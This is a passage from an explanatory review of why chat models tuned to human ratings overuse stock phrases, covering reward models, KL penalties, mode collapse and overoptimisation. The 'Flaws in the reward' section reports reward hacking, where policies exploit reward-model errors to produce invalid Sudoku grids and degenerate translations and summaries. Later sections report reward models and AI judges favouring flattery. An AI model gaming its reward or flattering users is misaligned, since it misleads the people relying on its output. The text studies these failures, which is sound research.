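# Repeated Stock Phrasing in Question-Answering Models Tuned to Human Ratings

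## How answers are tuned to human ratings

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on language models, programs that produce text one small piece at a time by estimating which piece comes next. Developers tune these models with human ratings. People compare answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. The tuned assistants handle a wide range of questions, but they also use *stock phrasing*, meaning that they repeat certain words, phrases, openings and sentence patterns across answers more often than the questions call for.

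*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reprints two answers from GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. An answer about cheese opens with "Certainly!" and a guide to cooking salmon opens with "Sure!", though neither word relates to the topic. "Certainly" was also among the ten phrases that best distinguished GPT-4o's answers from those of four rival models. Sentence patterns can also recur across topics. In *Perché i chatbot sono fissati con* (2026), the Italian newspaper Il Post illustrates the "not only X but Y" pattern with three invented answers that most chatbot users will recognise. A Greek dish is not only delicious but a cornerstone of Greek cooking, Paris is not only the city of love but a major European capital, and a method for treating a dying plant not only might save it but also saves time.

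The definition includes the words "more often than the questions call for" because some repetition is correct. Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026), in *SlopBench*, gave 18 models the same writing tasks up to ten times each and counted how often a model's attempts began with the same five words. Some tasks were emails, and ten emails to one person may properly start with the same greeting, so they also checked the count with greetings removed.

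### What repeats

Single words are the easiest kind of stock phrasing to count. OpenAI's *where the goblins came from* reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Most cases involve more ordinary words. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* describes a comparison of texts about diabetes in which ChatGPT favoured "glucose" and Google's Gemini favoured "blood sugar".

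Models also repeat whole phrases. According to a WIRED report relayed in Futurism's *Don't Fall*, ChatGPT often uses a Chinese sentence that translates literally as "I will catch you steadily", an offer to talk about the user's feelings. Lists of such phrases need careful interpretation. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) ranks the two-word phrases that distinguish each of several models. The list for GLM-4-32B includes "beautifully captures" and "resonates deeply", which would fit almost any subject. The list for gpt-oss-20b includes "merkle root", a term from cryptography, and according to the paper, this list partly reflects what the model was writing about.

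A sentence construction can recur while every word in it changes. The best-known example is the "not X, but Y" family, which Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, traces to a figure of speech in Cicero and Quintilian. Its variants include "It is not X, it is Y" and "X? No. Y". In an Atlantic article that appeared in Bulgarian on Vesti.bg as *Малката фраза, която издава ИИ и която хората вече копират*, OpenAI's product manager for model behaviour concedes that ChatGPT uses the construction too often. Whether a given model overuses it seems to depend on the genre. Boggia found that three sizes of Anthropic's Claude used it 33.5 times per 10,000 words in speeches, compared with 14.9 for human orators, but 1.3 times in informal question-and-answer writing, compared with 8.2 for people. The samples were small and neither difference would survive a strict correction for the number of genres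 tested, so this evidence is only suggestive.

The largest unit that repeats is the layout of a whole answer. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) labelled the function of each part of the replies that models and people wrote to Reddit users seeking support. The models tended to restate the person's situation and call the feelings understandable, then move to advice and information, often with more reassurance mixed in. One reply, to somebody whose rage at a video game had led to self-harm, opens with sympathy, lists numbered strategies under bold headings, and ends by saying that well-being matters more than any game. A template built from three models' replies fitted 60–83% of replies from three newer models and about 6% of human replies to the same posts. Two answers can share this layout with hardly a phrase in common,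 so counting repeated words would miss it.

### One model or many

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports both *intra-model repetition*, where one model repeats itself, and *inter-model homogeneity*, where different models give similar answers. For example, when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from Alibaba's Qwen family returned exactly the same line: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." How alike models are in general is disputed. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that answers to the same prompt will resemble each other more than answers to unrelated prompts anyway.

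Models also have their own verbal habits. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of five assistants had written a text, and it was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The texts answered thousands of different prompts, so the classifier must have relied on features that persist across prompts. Models can differ in these habits and still converge on the same ideas, as with the shared motto.

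Jiang and colleagues put each question to a model 50 times, which measures how much its answers to that question vary. Stock phrasing is wording that recurs across answers to different questions, such as the ones about cheese and salmon. A model could do badly on one of these measures and well on the other.

### From base model to reward model

Tuning starts from a *base model*, which developers have trained only to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, explain why this training falls short. It does not distinguish between a serious error, such as inventing a fact, and a trivial one, such as picking the wrong synonym. It also trains the model to imitate poor writing along with good. Their experiment, in which models summarised Reddit posts, is a useful example because it shows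 each stage of tuning separately.

The next stage is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model imitates example answers. Stiennon and colleagues used about 123,000 filtered Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summaries. The examples for a general assistant cover many more tasks, and models write a good share of the answers. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) drew 50,000 examples from a public collection in which people had written 45.2% of the sampled answers and models such as ChatGPT had written the rest.

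Raters then compare answers, reading two responses to the same question and picking the better one. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors for the summarisation project, and the published dataset holds 64,832 comparisons. Raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so even careful judges disagreed on roughly one pair in four. By design, raters don't see how the model answered anyone else, so a comparison can't show whether an opening is new or one the model has used many times.

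People cannot judge every answer that a model produces in training, so developers train a second model to predict their choices. This *reward model* reads a question and an answer and returns a single number, *r*. The numbers get their meaning from the logistic function, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two scores are equal, the formula gives 50%. If answer A scores 1 point more than answer B, e^−1 is about 0.37, and 1 / 1.37 is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a rater would choose A about 73% of the time. A lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Adding 10 to both scores changes no prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between them.

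Training adjusts the reward model to give high probability to the choices that raters made. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the model scores the rater's preferred answer 1 point higher than the other, the loss is about 0.31, and if it scores that answer 1 point lower, the loss is about 1.31. Over many thousands of comparisons, training raises the scores of answers that have any features that predict a rater's approval.

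The resulting reward model is a useful predictor of people's choices, but it still makes many errors. Chang and colleagues tested one reward model on pairs of chatbot answers that real users had chosen between, and it agreed with the users 76.7% of the time. A rule that always picked the longer answer agreed 65.1% of the time.

### Raising the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-n*, which means drawing *n* answers from the language model, scoring them all and keeping the top one. This leaves the language model unchanged, but every question takes *n* answers' worth of computing.

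In reinforcement learning, the answering model, called the *policy*, writes an answer and receives a score, and an algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. Stiennon and colleagues used an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) to train their summarisation policy for about a million rounds. A newer algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), generates several answers to each question and favours those that score above the group's average. The whole procedure, from comparisons to tuned policy, is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

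Without a constraint, training would push the policy toward the highest-scoring answers, including those the reward model scores wrongly. Developers therefore usually add a *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. For each answer, training divides the probability that the policy now gives it by the probability that the starting model gave it. The logarithm of that ratio, multiplied by a weight β, is subtracted from the score. For example, if an answer is now ten times as probable as it was at the start and β is 0.1, the answer loses about 0.23 points, because the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

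Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the answers similar to those on which the reward model was trained. The researchers also varied β and asked raters to judge the resulting summaries. Past a certain point, optimising harder for the reward model's score made the summaries worse, a failure known as *overoptimisation*. Reinforcement learning with PPO typically moves much further from the starting model than best-of-n does, according to *Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF.

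*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It increases the probability of the rater's preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. The method is based on a formula for the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty.

Human comparisons are no longer the only source of reward. Many developers have AI models do some of the rating, and they train on tasks that a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass tests. Some also use feedback from the public. Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o whose reward drew partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Chang and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that counts word sequences shared with a reference answer. Current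 assistants have usually been trained on several of these kinds of reward, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which one produced a particular habit.

### What the training questions cover

The *training distribution* is the mix of questions and answers used in tuning, including the share of each type. Small decisions can change it a lot. Chang and colleagues started with 939,000 examples from 18 sources, sampled 50,000 that were mostly about writing, and trained on the 5,000 where the untuned model's answers overlapped least with the references. Their training distribution would have been quite different from a general assistant's.

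A *coverage gap* is a type of question that users ask but that is rare or absent in the training data. Requests to critique an argument are a likely example. Some early systems, including OpenAI's WebGPT, were trained mostly on requests to explain a topic, which is a different task from judging where an argument holds or fails.

Gaps in the comparisons matter because training corrects the reward model's scores only on pairs that raters judged. The model still scores answers to new kinds of questions, and users cannot tell from the score alone whether the training data included thousands of similar comparisons or none. Suppose raters of explanations mostly preferred clear, well-organised answers. A reward model trained on those preferences may give a high score to a clear, well-organised critique that misses the flaw in an argument, because raters never penalised that mistake in the comparisons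 it learned from.

The effects of tuning on ratings do carry over to new material to some extent. The policies that Stiennon and colleagues tuned on Reddit posts also summarized news articles nearly as well as the human-written references, with no tuning on news. But the task was still summarization, and writing a critique is a different task. The KL penalty does little to help with this because it keeps the policy close to its starting model, and if the supervised examples also left out critiques, that model was not tuned to write them either.

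## Why optimising a rating can narrow wording

A phrase that raters only slightly prefer can become a stock phrase. Training favours whatever scores higher, so a small advantage in score can make the policy use the phrase much more often. Researchers have several explanations for this, most of them under the name *mode collapse*, which means that a model puts most of its probability on a few answers. Some of these explanations would hold even if the reward model were perfect.

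### The optimum under a KL penalty

Imagine that training has continued until no change to the policy could improve the result. The policy's probabilities then follow a simple formula. For a single question, let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives to an answer y, let π(y) be the policy's probability for it, and let r(y) be its score. Training with a KL penalty of weight β maximises

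Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The sums run over every possible answer, so the first part is the average score and the second is the average penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the optimum. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivation includes a constant λ (a Lagrange multiplier) to enforce this, and then sets the derivative for each answer to zero:

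r(y) − β (log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for log π(y) gives log π₀(y) + r(y)/β, plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, the optimal policy takes the starting model's probabilities, multiplies each by exp(r/β) and rescales.

Z cancels in the ratio of two answers' probabilities. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this ratio equals the starting ratio times exp(score gap/β). A modest difference in score can therefore make one answer vastly more probable than the other.

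For example, suppose raters choose an answer with a certain opening phrase over an otherwise identical answer without it 52.4% of the time, a figure from a controlled experiment. Under the logistic formula, this corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096. Suppose also that the starting model uses the phrase in 5% of its answers, and that the phrase adds 0.096 to the score whatever the rest of the answer contains. The starting odds of using the phrase are 1 to 19, and the optimum multiplies them by exp(0.096/β).

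| β | Factor applied to the odds | Share of answers with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 12% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 26% |
| 0.02 | 122 | 87% |

These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any particular assistant, but they show that a phrase can appear in most answers even when raters are nearly indifferent to it. In this example, the phrase appears in more than half of answers once β falls below about 0.033. GX-Chen and colleagues consider a gap of 0.1 with β at 0.001, a setting they describe as common, where the factor exceeds 10^43. However, β can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

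The KL penalty rules out total collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every answer with nonzero probability before training keeps nonzero probability at the optimum, and describes this as preventing mode collapse. This guarantee is weak for a reader, because a model can meet it and still use the same phrase in 87% of its answers.

Optimising without any penalty gives a more extreme result. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) give the example of two answers that split raters 51% to 49%. A reward model that captures this split perfectly scores the first answer slightly higher, and a policy that only maximises the score will then produce that answer every time.

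Xiao and colleagues also argue that the penalty introduces bias, because it carries over the starting model's tendencies. Suppose the starting model gives one of two answers 90% of the time, and raters prefer that answer 70% to 30%. With β at 1, the optimal model gives that answer about 95% of the time, which is higher than both the starting model's 90% and the raters' 70%. A better reward model would not help, since the example already assumes a perfect one.

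### Whether a different penalty would help

Some researchers blame the narrowing on the direction of the KL penalty. The usual version, *reverse* KL, averages over the policy's own answers. *ARMOR* (2026), which studies training on reasoning tasks, points out that this version penalises the policy for writing text that is unlikely under the starting model, but not for dropping good answers that the starting model would have given. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) also attributes collapse to the "mode-seeking" nature of reverse KL. It proposes a training method that approximates *forward* KL, which averages over the reference answers and so penalises the policy for dropping any of them.

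GX-Chen and colleagues dispute this explanation. The intuition behind it comes from fitting a simple curve, such as a single bell curve, to a distribution with more peaks than the curve can cover. A language model is flexible enough to match almost any distribution, so the result depends on the shape of the optimum it is moving toward. Either penalty can produce a varied or narrow optimum, depending on β, the scores and the starting probabilities.

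The phrase example supports them. Their formula for the optimum under a forward penalty puts the phrase in about 21% of answers at β = 0.1, 53% at β = 0.05 and 80% at β = 0.02. The forward penalty therefore does better than the usual one only at β = 0.02, and considerably worse at the other two settings. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a study of training on tasks with checkable answers, proves a related result for whole strategies. Under a forward penalty, one strategy still takes at least 90% of the probability if its lead in score is large enough relative to β. A lead of 9.5 times β is enough for a strategy that starts at 5%.

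GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the scores instead. Their method sets a threshold for a good answer and adjusts the scores of all answers above it, giving extra reward to those the starting model rarely wrote. At the optimum, every answer above the threshold is equally likely. This would remove the advantage of a slightly preferred phrase if the answers with and without it are both above the threshold.

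### Choosing the best of several answers

Best-of-n has no β, so it needs a separate calculation. Suppose the starting model uses the phrase in 5% of its answers, and any answer with the phrase beats every answer without it. The selected answer then lacks the phrase only if all n drafts lack it. With 64 independent drafts, the probability of that is 0.95^64, or just under 4%, so best-of-64 raises the share of answers containing the phrase from 5% to about 96%.

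This figure is an upper bound for any scoring rule, because a rule can select the phrase only when at least one draft contains it. The bound is lower for rarer phrases. If the starting model used the phrase in one answer out of 1,000, best-of-64 could raise that to only about 6% of answers, even if the reward model scored drafts only on whether they contained it.

A weak preference has much less effect, because the drafts also differ in accuracy, clarity, length and other features that affect the score. Suppose these differences give the scores a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the phrase adds 0.096 points. The winning draft will typically score more than 2 points above average, and nearly all of that lead will come from other features. Under these assumptions, best-of-64 raises the phrase's frequency from 5% to only about 6%.

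Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use an exact formula for the KL divergence between best-of-n and the starting model, log n − (n − 1)/n. This gives about 3.2 for 64 drafts and only about 5.9 for 1,000. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, since each step starts from the policy the last step produced. A faint preference for a phrase is therefore more of a concern in reinforcement learning than in a single round of best-of-n.

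### Scoring one answer at a time

The reward model scores each answer separately, so the calculations so far give a high-scoring phrase the same value however often the model uses it. If "Certainly!" adds 0.096 points to the score of the first answer, it adds 0.096 points to the score of the hundredth. A person who reads all hundred answers may like the phrase at first and be tired of it by the end, but the training objective has no term for that change.

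If someone asks for a random number between 1 and 10, 7 is a good answer. A model that always answers 7 is not choosing randomly, but no rater could mark any single 7 as a mistake. The fault is how often the model answers 7, which a score for one answer does not measure.

Some loss of variety is desirable. If the evidence makes a claim 80% likely, a model should tell everyone who asks that the claim is probably true, rather than telling four people "yes" and the fifth "no". When a question has one best answer, the model should give it every time. Openings and turns of phrase are different, because many are equally good and the reader benefits from variation.

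*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a formal version of this argument. It attributes the pressure toward collapse to maximising average reward, and argues that a KL penalty only opposes that pressure and needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing the reward for an outcome by the policy's current probability of producing it. An outcome that the policy produces half the time then receives twice its ordinary reward, while an equally good one produced 5% of the time receives twenty times its ordinary reward. A policy trained this way produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards.

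Xiao and colleagues get a similar result with a different method. They replace the KL penalty with a term that subtracts the logarithm of the policy's own probability, so an answer becomes less valuable as it becomes more common. If raters split 70% to 30% between two answers, the optimal policy also gives them 70% and 30% of the time. The simplest version failed badly on a small model, OPT-1.3B. Its *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable the text is, was 2,343.56, compared with about 7 under the usual penalty. The researchers suggest that the reward model had assigned some reward to meaningless text, which the new term did nothing to discourage. They then applied the new term only to answers that were reasonably likely under the starting model, and kept the usual penalty for the rest. This restricted version came 29% to 41% closer to the reward model's preferences than standard training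 did.

Matching preferences would not necessarily fix stock phrasing, though. In the phrase example, a policy that matched a 52.4% preference for the version of an answer with the phrase would use the phrase 52.4% of the time, up from 5%. Someone who slightly prefers an answer with "Certainly!" may not want to see the word in half of all answers.

Both remedies also work within a single question, making an answer less valuable when the policy gives it often to that question. If the same opening appears in an answer about cheese and an answer about salmon, neither formula counts the two uses together, because each question has its own set of outcomes. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys other methods, including some that keep good but rare answers in the training data and one that rewards novelty and surprise directly. To discourage a stock phrase in particular, a developer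 would need a reward that accounts for answers to other questions.

### A preference for familiar text

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) look at where raters' preferences come from. Research in psychology suggests that people like text that is familiar and easy to process, and tend to find it more truthful. If raters do this when they judge answers, part of every score will reflect how typical the wording is. Zhang and colleagues call this *typicality bias*.

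Their model splits the score into two parts. One is the answer's true usefulness. The other is α log π₀(y), where α is the strength of the bias and π₀(y), the starting model's probability for the answer, stands in for how typical it is. Putting this score into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true usefulness/β)

The second factor is the same for all equally useful answers, so their probabilities after training are proportional to their starting probabilities raised to the power 1 + α/β. Without bias, the power is 1 and training leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, but any positive bias raises the power above 1 and shifts probability from rarer answers to more common ones. For example, if the starting model gives two equally useful answers in a ratio of 60 to 40 and α equals β, the power is 2 and the ratio becomes about 69 to 31.

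To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question with equal correctness ratings, the answer that was more probable under a base model also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 using GLM 4.5. Moving from one standard deviation below average typicality to one above raised an answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 17 to 19 percentage points. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates of α fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

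This is good evidence that raters favour probable text, at least in one dataset. It is weaker evidence of how much this affects a trained policy, because the estimate and the formula use different units. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from the average log-probability per *token*, the small piece of text a language model produces at each step. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is 200 times as large for a 200-token answer. An α of 0.57 per token therefore corresponds to about 0.003 for the whole answer. With β at 0.1, the power would be about 1.03, which would barely change the starting probabilities. With β at 0.001, it would be nearly 4. The published estimate therefore does not show whether typicality bias causes severe narrowing, which depends heavily on β and answer length.

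Equally correct answers can still differ in quality, so the more probable ones may also have been clearer or better organised. The formula also uses the same model to measure typicality and as the starting point for training, whereas in practice training usually starts from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning.

If raters are biased towards conventional answers, collecting more comparisons will measure that bias more precisely but will not remove it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve this preference.

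Zhang and colleagues also propose a workaround that requires no training. The user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. They reason that a request for one joke most typically gets a particular joke, but a request for a distribution most typically gets a varied set. In tests on poems, stories and jokes, this *verbalized sampling* increased a measure of diversity to 1.6 to 2.1 times its level under direct requests.

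Much of the gain seems to come from asking for a list. For jokes, the average diversity score was 30.0 when the researchers asked directly, 58.8 when they asked for several jokes and 62.5 when they also asked for probabilities. Asking for probabilities accounted for a larger share of the gain for poems, where the scores were 11.4, 18.3 and 21.9. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling had no advantage over a plain request for all the answers. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers, compared with 77.6% for the original verbalized-sampling prompt.

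When asked directly to name a US state, Claude 4 Sonnet said "California" 95 times out of 100. With verbalized sampling, it named California only 5 times in 100 and gave 20 different states. But each verbalized sampling request asked for 20 candidates, so the 100 candidates came from just five lists. California therefore appeared about once per list, and if no list contained repeats, all five lists named the same 20 states. Verbalized sampling produced variety within each list but very little between lists.

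### Pushing the score past its peak

In 2022, Gao and colleagues used models from the GPT-3 family to make the classic measurements of overoptimisation, the failure that Stiennon and colleagues saw in their summaries. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which the researchers used to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised answers for the proxy's score and measured how the gold score changed.

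The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed two simple curves:

- for best-of-n, d(a − b·d)
- for reinforcement learning, d(a − b·log d)

Here, a describes how quickly the score improves at first, and b describes how strongly the proxy's errors lower it. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = a/(2b). The researchers fitted this curve to results with up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved gold scores.

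A fall in the gold score suggests that the proxy has systematic errors, such as giving credit for a feature beyond the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues show that if the errors were independent, well-behaved noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall.

The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and similar methods, with quality judged by GPT-4. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length did not fix the problem. A stock phrase is also a simple feature, so it could plausibly spread in the same way, though this experiment didn't test that.

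Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL divergence that developers allow or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The rule closely fitted their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. Because of the logarithm, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the limit by only about 12%. Developers who allow more divergence than their data supports risk optimising the proxy's mistakes.

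Overoptimisation and stock phrasing can occur separately. If raters have a real but slight preference for a phrase, it can spread through most answers while the quality of each answer, judged alone, continues to improve. The gold score in these experiments would not reveal this repetition, because the gold model also scores one answer at a time. A policy could start every answer with the same sentence while its gold score was still rising.

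### Which phrase wins, and how close training comes

The formula for the optimum can be used to calculate how far a phrase will spread, but only if its starting share and its effect on the score are already known. Both strongly affect the result. At β = 0.02, the same 0.096-point advantage that lifts a phrase from 5% to 87% lifts one that starts at 0.1% to only about 11%. Nobody could have predicted from the formula alone that ChatGPT would start using the word "goblin" so often.

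It is also unclear how close real training comes to the optimum. Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in most of their reinforcement-learning runs. As the penalty approaches zero, the formula's optimum approaches a policy that gives only the highest-scoring answer, so the actual result depends on when training stops. When they varied the penalty, its effect on the gold score resembled that of stopping early. A policy that stops well short of the optimum will have narrowed less than the formula implies.

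The formula treats each question separately, but one network answers all of them. Training it to use a phrase on one kind of question may make the phrase more likely on others, even where it does not increase the reward.

Finally, the model may already repeat stock phrases before it is tuned on ratings. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that supervised fine-tuning can make a model's outputs either less varied or more varied than its target, depending on the model and the data. If training on example answers has already led a model to open half its answers with "Certainly!", a 0.096-point advantage at β = 0.1 would raise that share to about 72%, and most of the repetition would have come from the examples rather than the ratings.

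## Controlled experiments on rewards, raters and training stages

Experiments can test where a phrase's scoring advantage comes from and whether training amplifies it. In some, researchers vary the reward and record the effect on the policy. In others, people choose between texts that differ mainly in vocabulary, or researchers compare one model's answers after each stage of training.

### Flaws in the reward

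Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, used Sudoku puzzles because a program can check whether a finished grid is valid. A small model completed partly filled grids, and its reward came from a classifier trained on a million labelled examples. The researchers planted 500 invalid grids among the examples labelled valid. All 500 ended in 7, and no other example did. The classifier was still right on 99.3% of test examples, but it rated 1,000 out of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 as valid.

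Only one in 2,000 training examples ended in 7, but during reinforcement learning the share of the model's grids with that ending rose to about 85%, and fewer than 15% of its grids were valid. Only the model trained on the reward had this problem. A model that simply imitated the examples labelled valid, including the planted errors, got 74.7% right. The flaw was extreme, though, because ending in 7 could turn a worthless answer into a top-scoring one, while a stock phrase changes the score only slightly.

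The same thing happened in translation, with no planted errors. Pang and colleagues trained a model to predict whether each word in a translation was free of error, using Chinese-to-English translations in which experts had marked the mistakes. The experts had found nothing wrong with 98.3% of the ellipses ("..."), so the model gave ellipses very high scores. Despite a KL penalty (β = 0.1), a translation system trained on those scores came to use an ellipsis in more than three-quarters of its translations. Its translations also matched human ones less closely than before.

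In another run the favoured word was "conduct", and a sentence about parents complaining on Facebook after a school sports day became one in which parents "have been able to conduct the campaign day". In a third run the favoured phrase was "in accordance with". The paper's introduction also describes a hypothetical system that fills its translations with "united nations". The favoured phrase changed from run to run, which fits the earlier point that nobody could have predicted "goblin" from the theory.

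Gaps in the reward model's training data caused similar failures. When every training grid ended in 1, the classifier accepted one of 1,000 invalid grids with that ending but 659 of 1,000 with other endings. In a summarisation task, the training data contained no summaries shorter than seven tokens, so the reward model had not learned to penalise very short ones. After reinforcement learning, more than 90% of the system's summaries had two tokens or fewer.

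These systems were small and specialised, and their rewards did not come from people comparing whole answers. Stiennon and colleagues did use such comparisons, and they published eight summaries from a heavily overoptimised policy. The Reddit posts covered topics such as taking up gymnastics, a broken fridge, old scars and a flatmate's secret rent. All eight summaries contain "negatively effecting", "dumbass", "pls" and a misspelling of "thoughtwise". The one about the fridge begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???"

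The eight summaries still convey roughly what each post was about, so this is stock phrasing in the strict sense. Another of the researchers' tests suggests that the pleas for help came from the reward model. They added "What should I do?" to the end of summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, the same size as the one used to train the overoptimised policy, scored the altered version higher about 66% of the time. A reward model with 6.7 billion parameters did so only about 26% of the time.

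The experiments show that reinforcement learning can amplify a small flaw in a reward until it affects nearly all of a model's output. They don't show how often this happens in commercial training, where developers use larger reward models, stop training earlier and collect new ratings on the policy's latest answers. With those precautions, developers should catch an ellipsis that appears in three-quarters of answers, but they are less likely to catch an ordinary phrase that appears in a quarter of them, because each of those answers looks fine when a rater reads it alone.

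### Length, lists and jargon

Reward models also favour broader features than single words, such as length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain from reinforcement learning came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of comparisons, one of which came from WebGPT, OpenAI's early question-answering system. On the WebGPT questions, training raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained.

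They then discarded the reward model and used a formula that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

The reward formula gives its highest score to answers at the target length L, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. A policy trained on this formula beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for a policy trained on the learned reward. On the other two datasets, the policy trained on the formula did slightly better than the one trained on the learned reward.

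The judges in these comparisons were OpenAI models simulating human raters, and they may themselves have favored longer answers. But length alone can't explain the 56%. The formula-trained policy's answers averaged only 118 tokens, while the longest of eight drafts from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to become more descriptive. The near-tie also reflects the weakness of the learned reward, which predicted people's choices on this dataset only 61.5% of the time.

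More recent reward models still rely on surface features. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite an answer to contain more of it, then rewrite the result to remove it. Both versions had therefore been rewritten, and they differed mainly in the feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the choices of four open reward models.

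The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs, and on more than half of those testing jargon or vagueness. They agreed with people much more often about lists, choosing the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and people usually preferred it too. So some of chatbots' formatting habits may reflect what raters want when they see one answer at a time.

The researchers also examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data used for all four reward models. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, raters had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. When only one contained a list, they had chosen it 65.5% of the time. In the controlled pairs, the five features had a weak negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12 on average) and a moderate positive correlation with a reward model's choices (+0.36). One likely reason for this difference is that jargon in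 ordinary data often appears with other qualities that raters like, so the reward model learns to score jargon itself more highly. The calculations in the previous section assumed that the reward model matched raters' preferences exactly. If it exaggerates them, a phrase could spread further than those calculations suggest.

Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the problem by adding comparisons in which the rejected answer contained the unwanted feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly through improvements on vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the correction went too far.

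The experiment did not train any policies, so it shows what these reward models would encourage, not what a chatbot would write. Among the commercial models it used as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Developers who replace human raters with AI models may therefore introduce preferences that people don't have.

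### Whether raters prefer the overused words

The 52.4% preference in the previous section's worked example comes from *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025). Juzek and Ward investigated why chatbots overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate". They hypothesized that raters slightly prefer texts containing such words, and that training on many ratings turns this preference into a strong habit.

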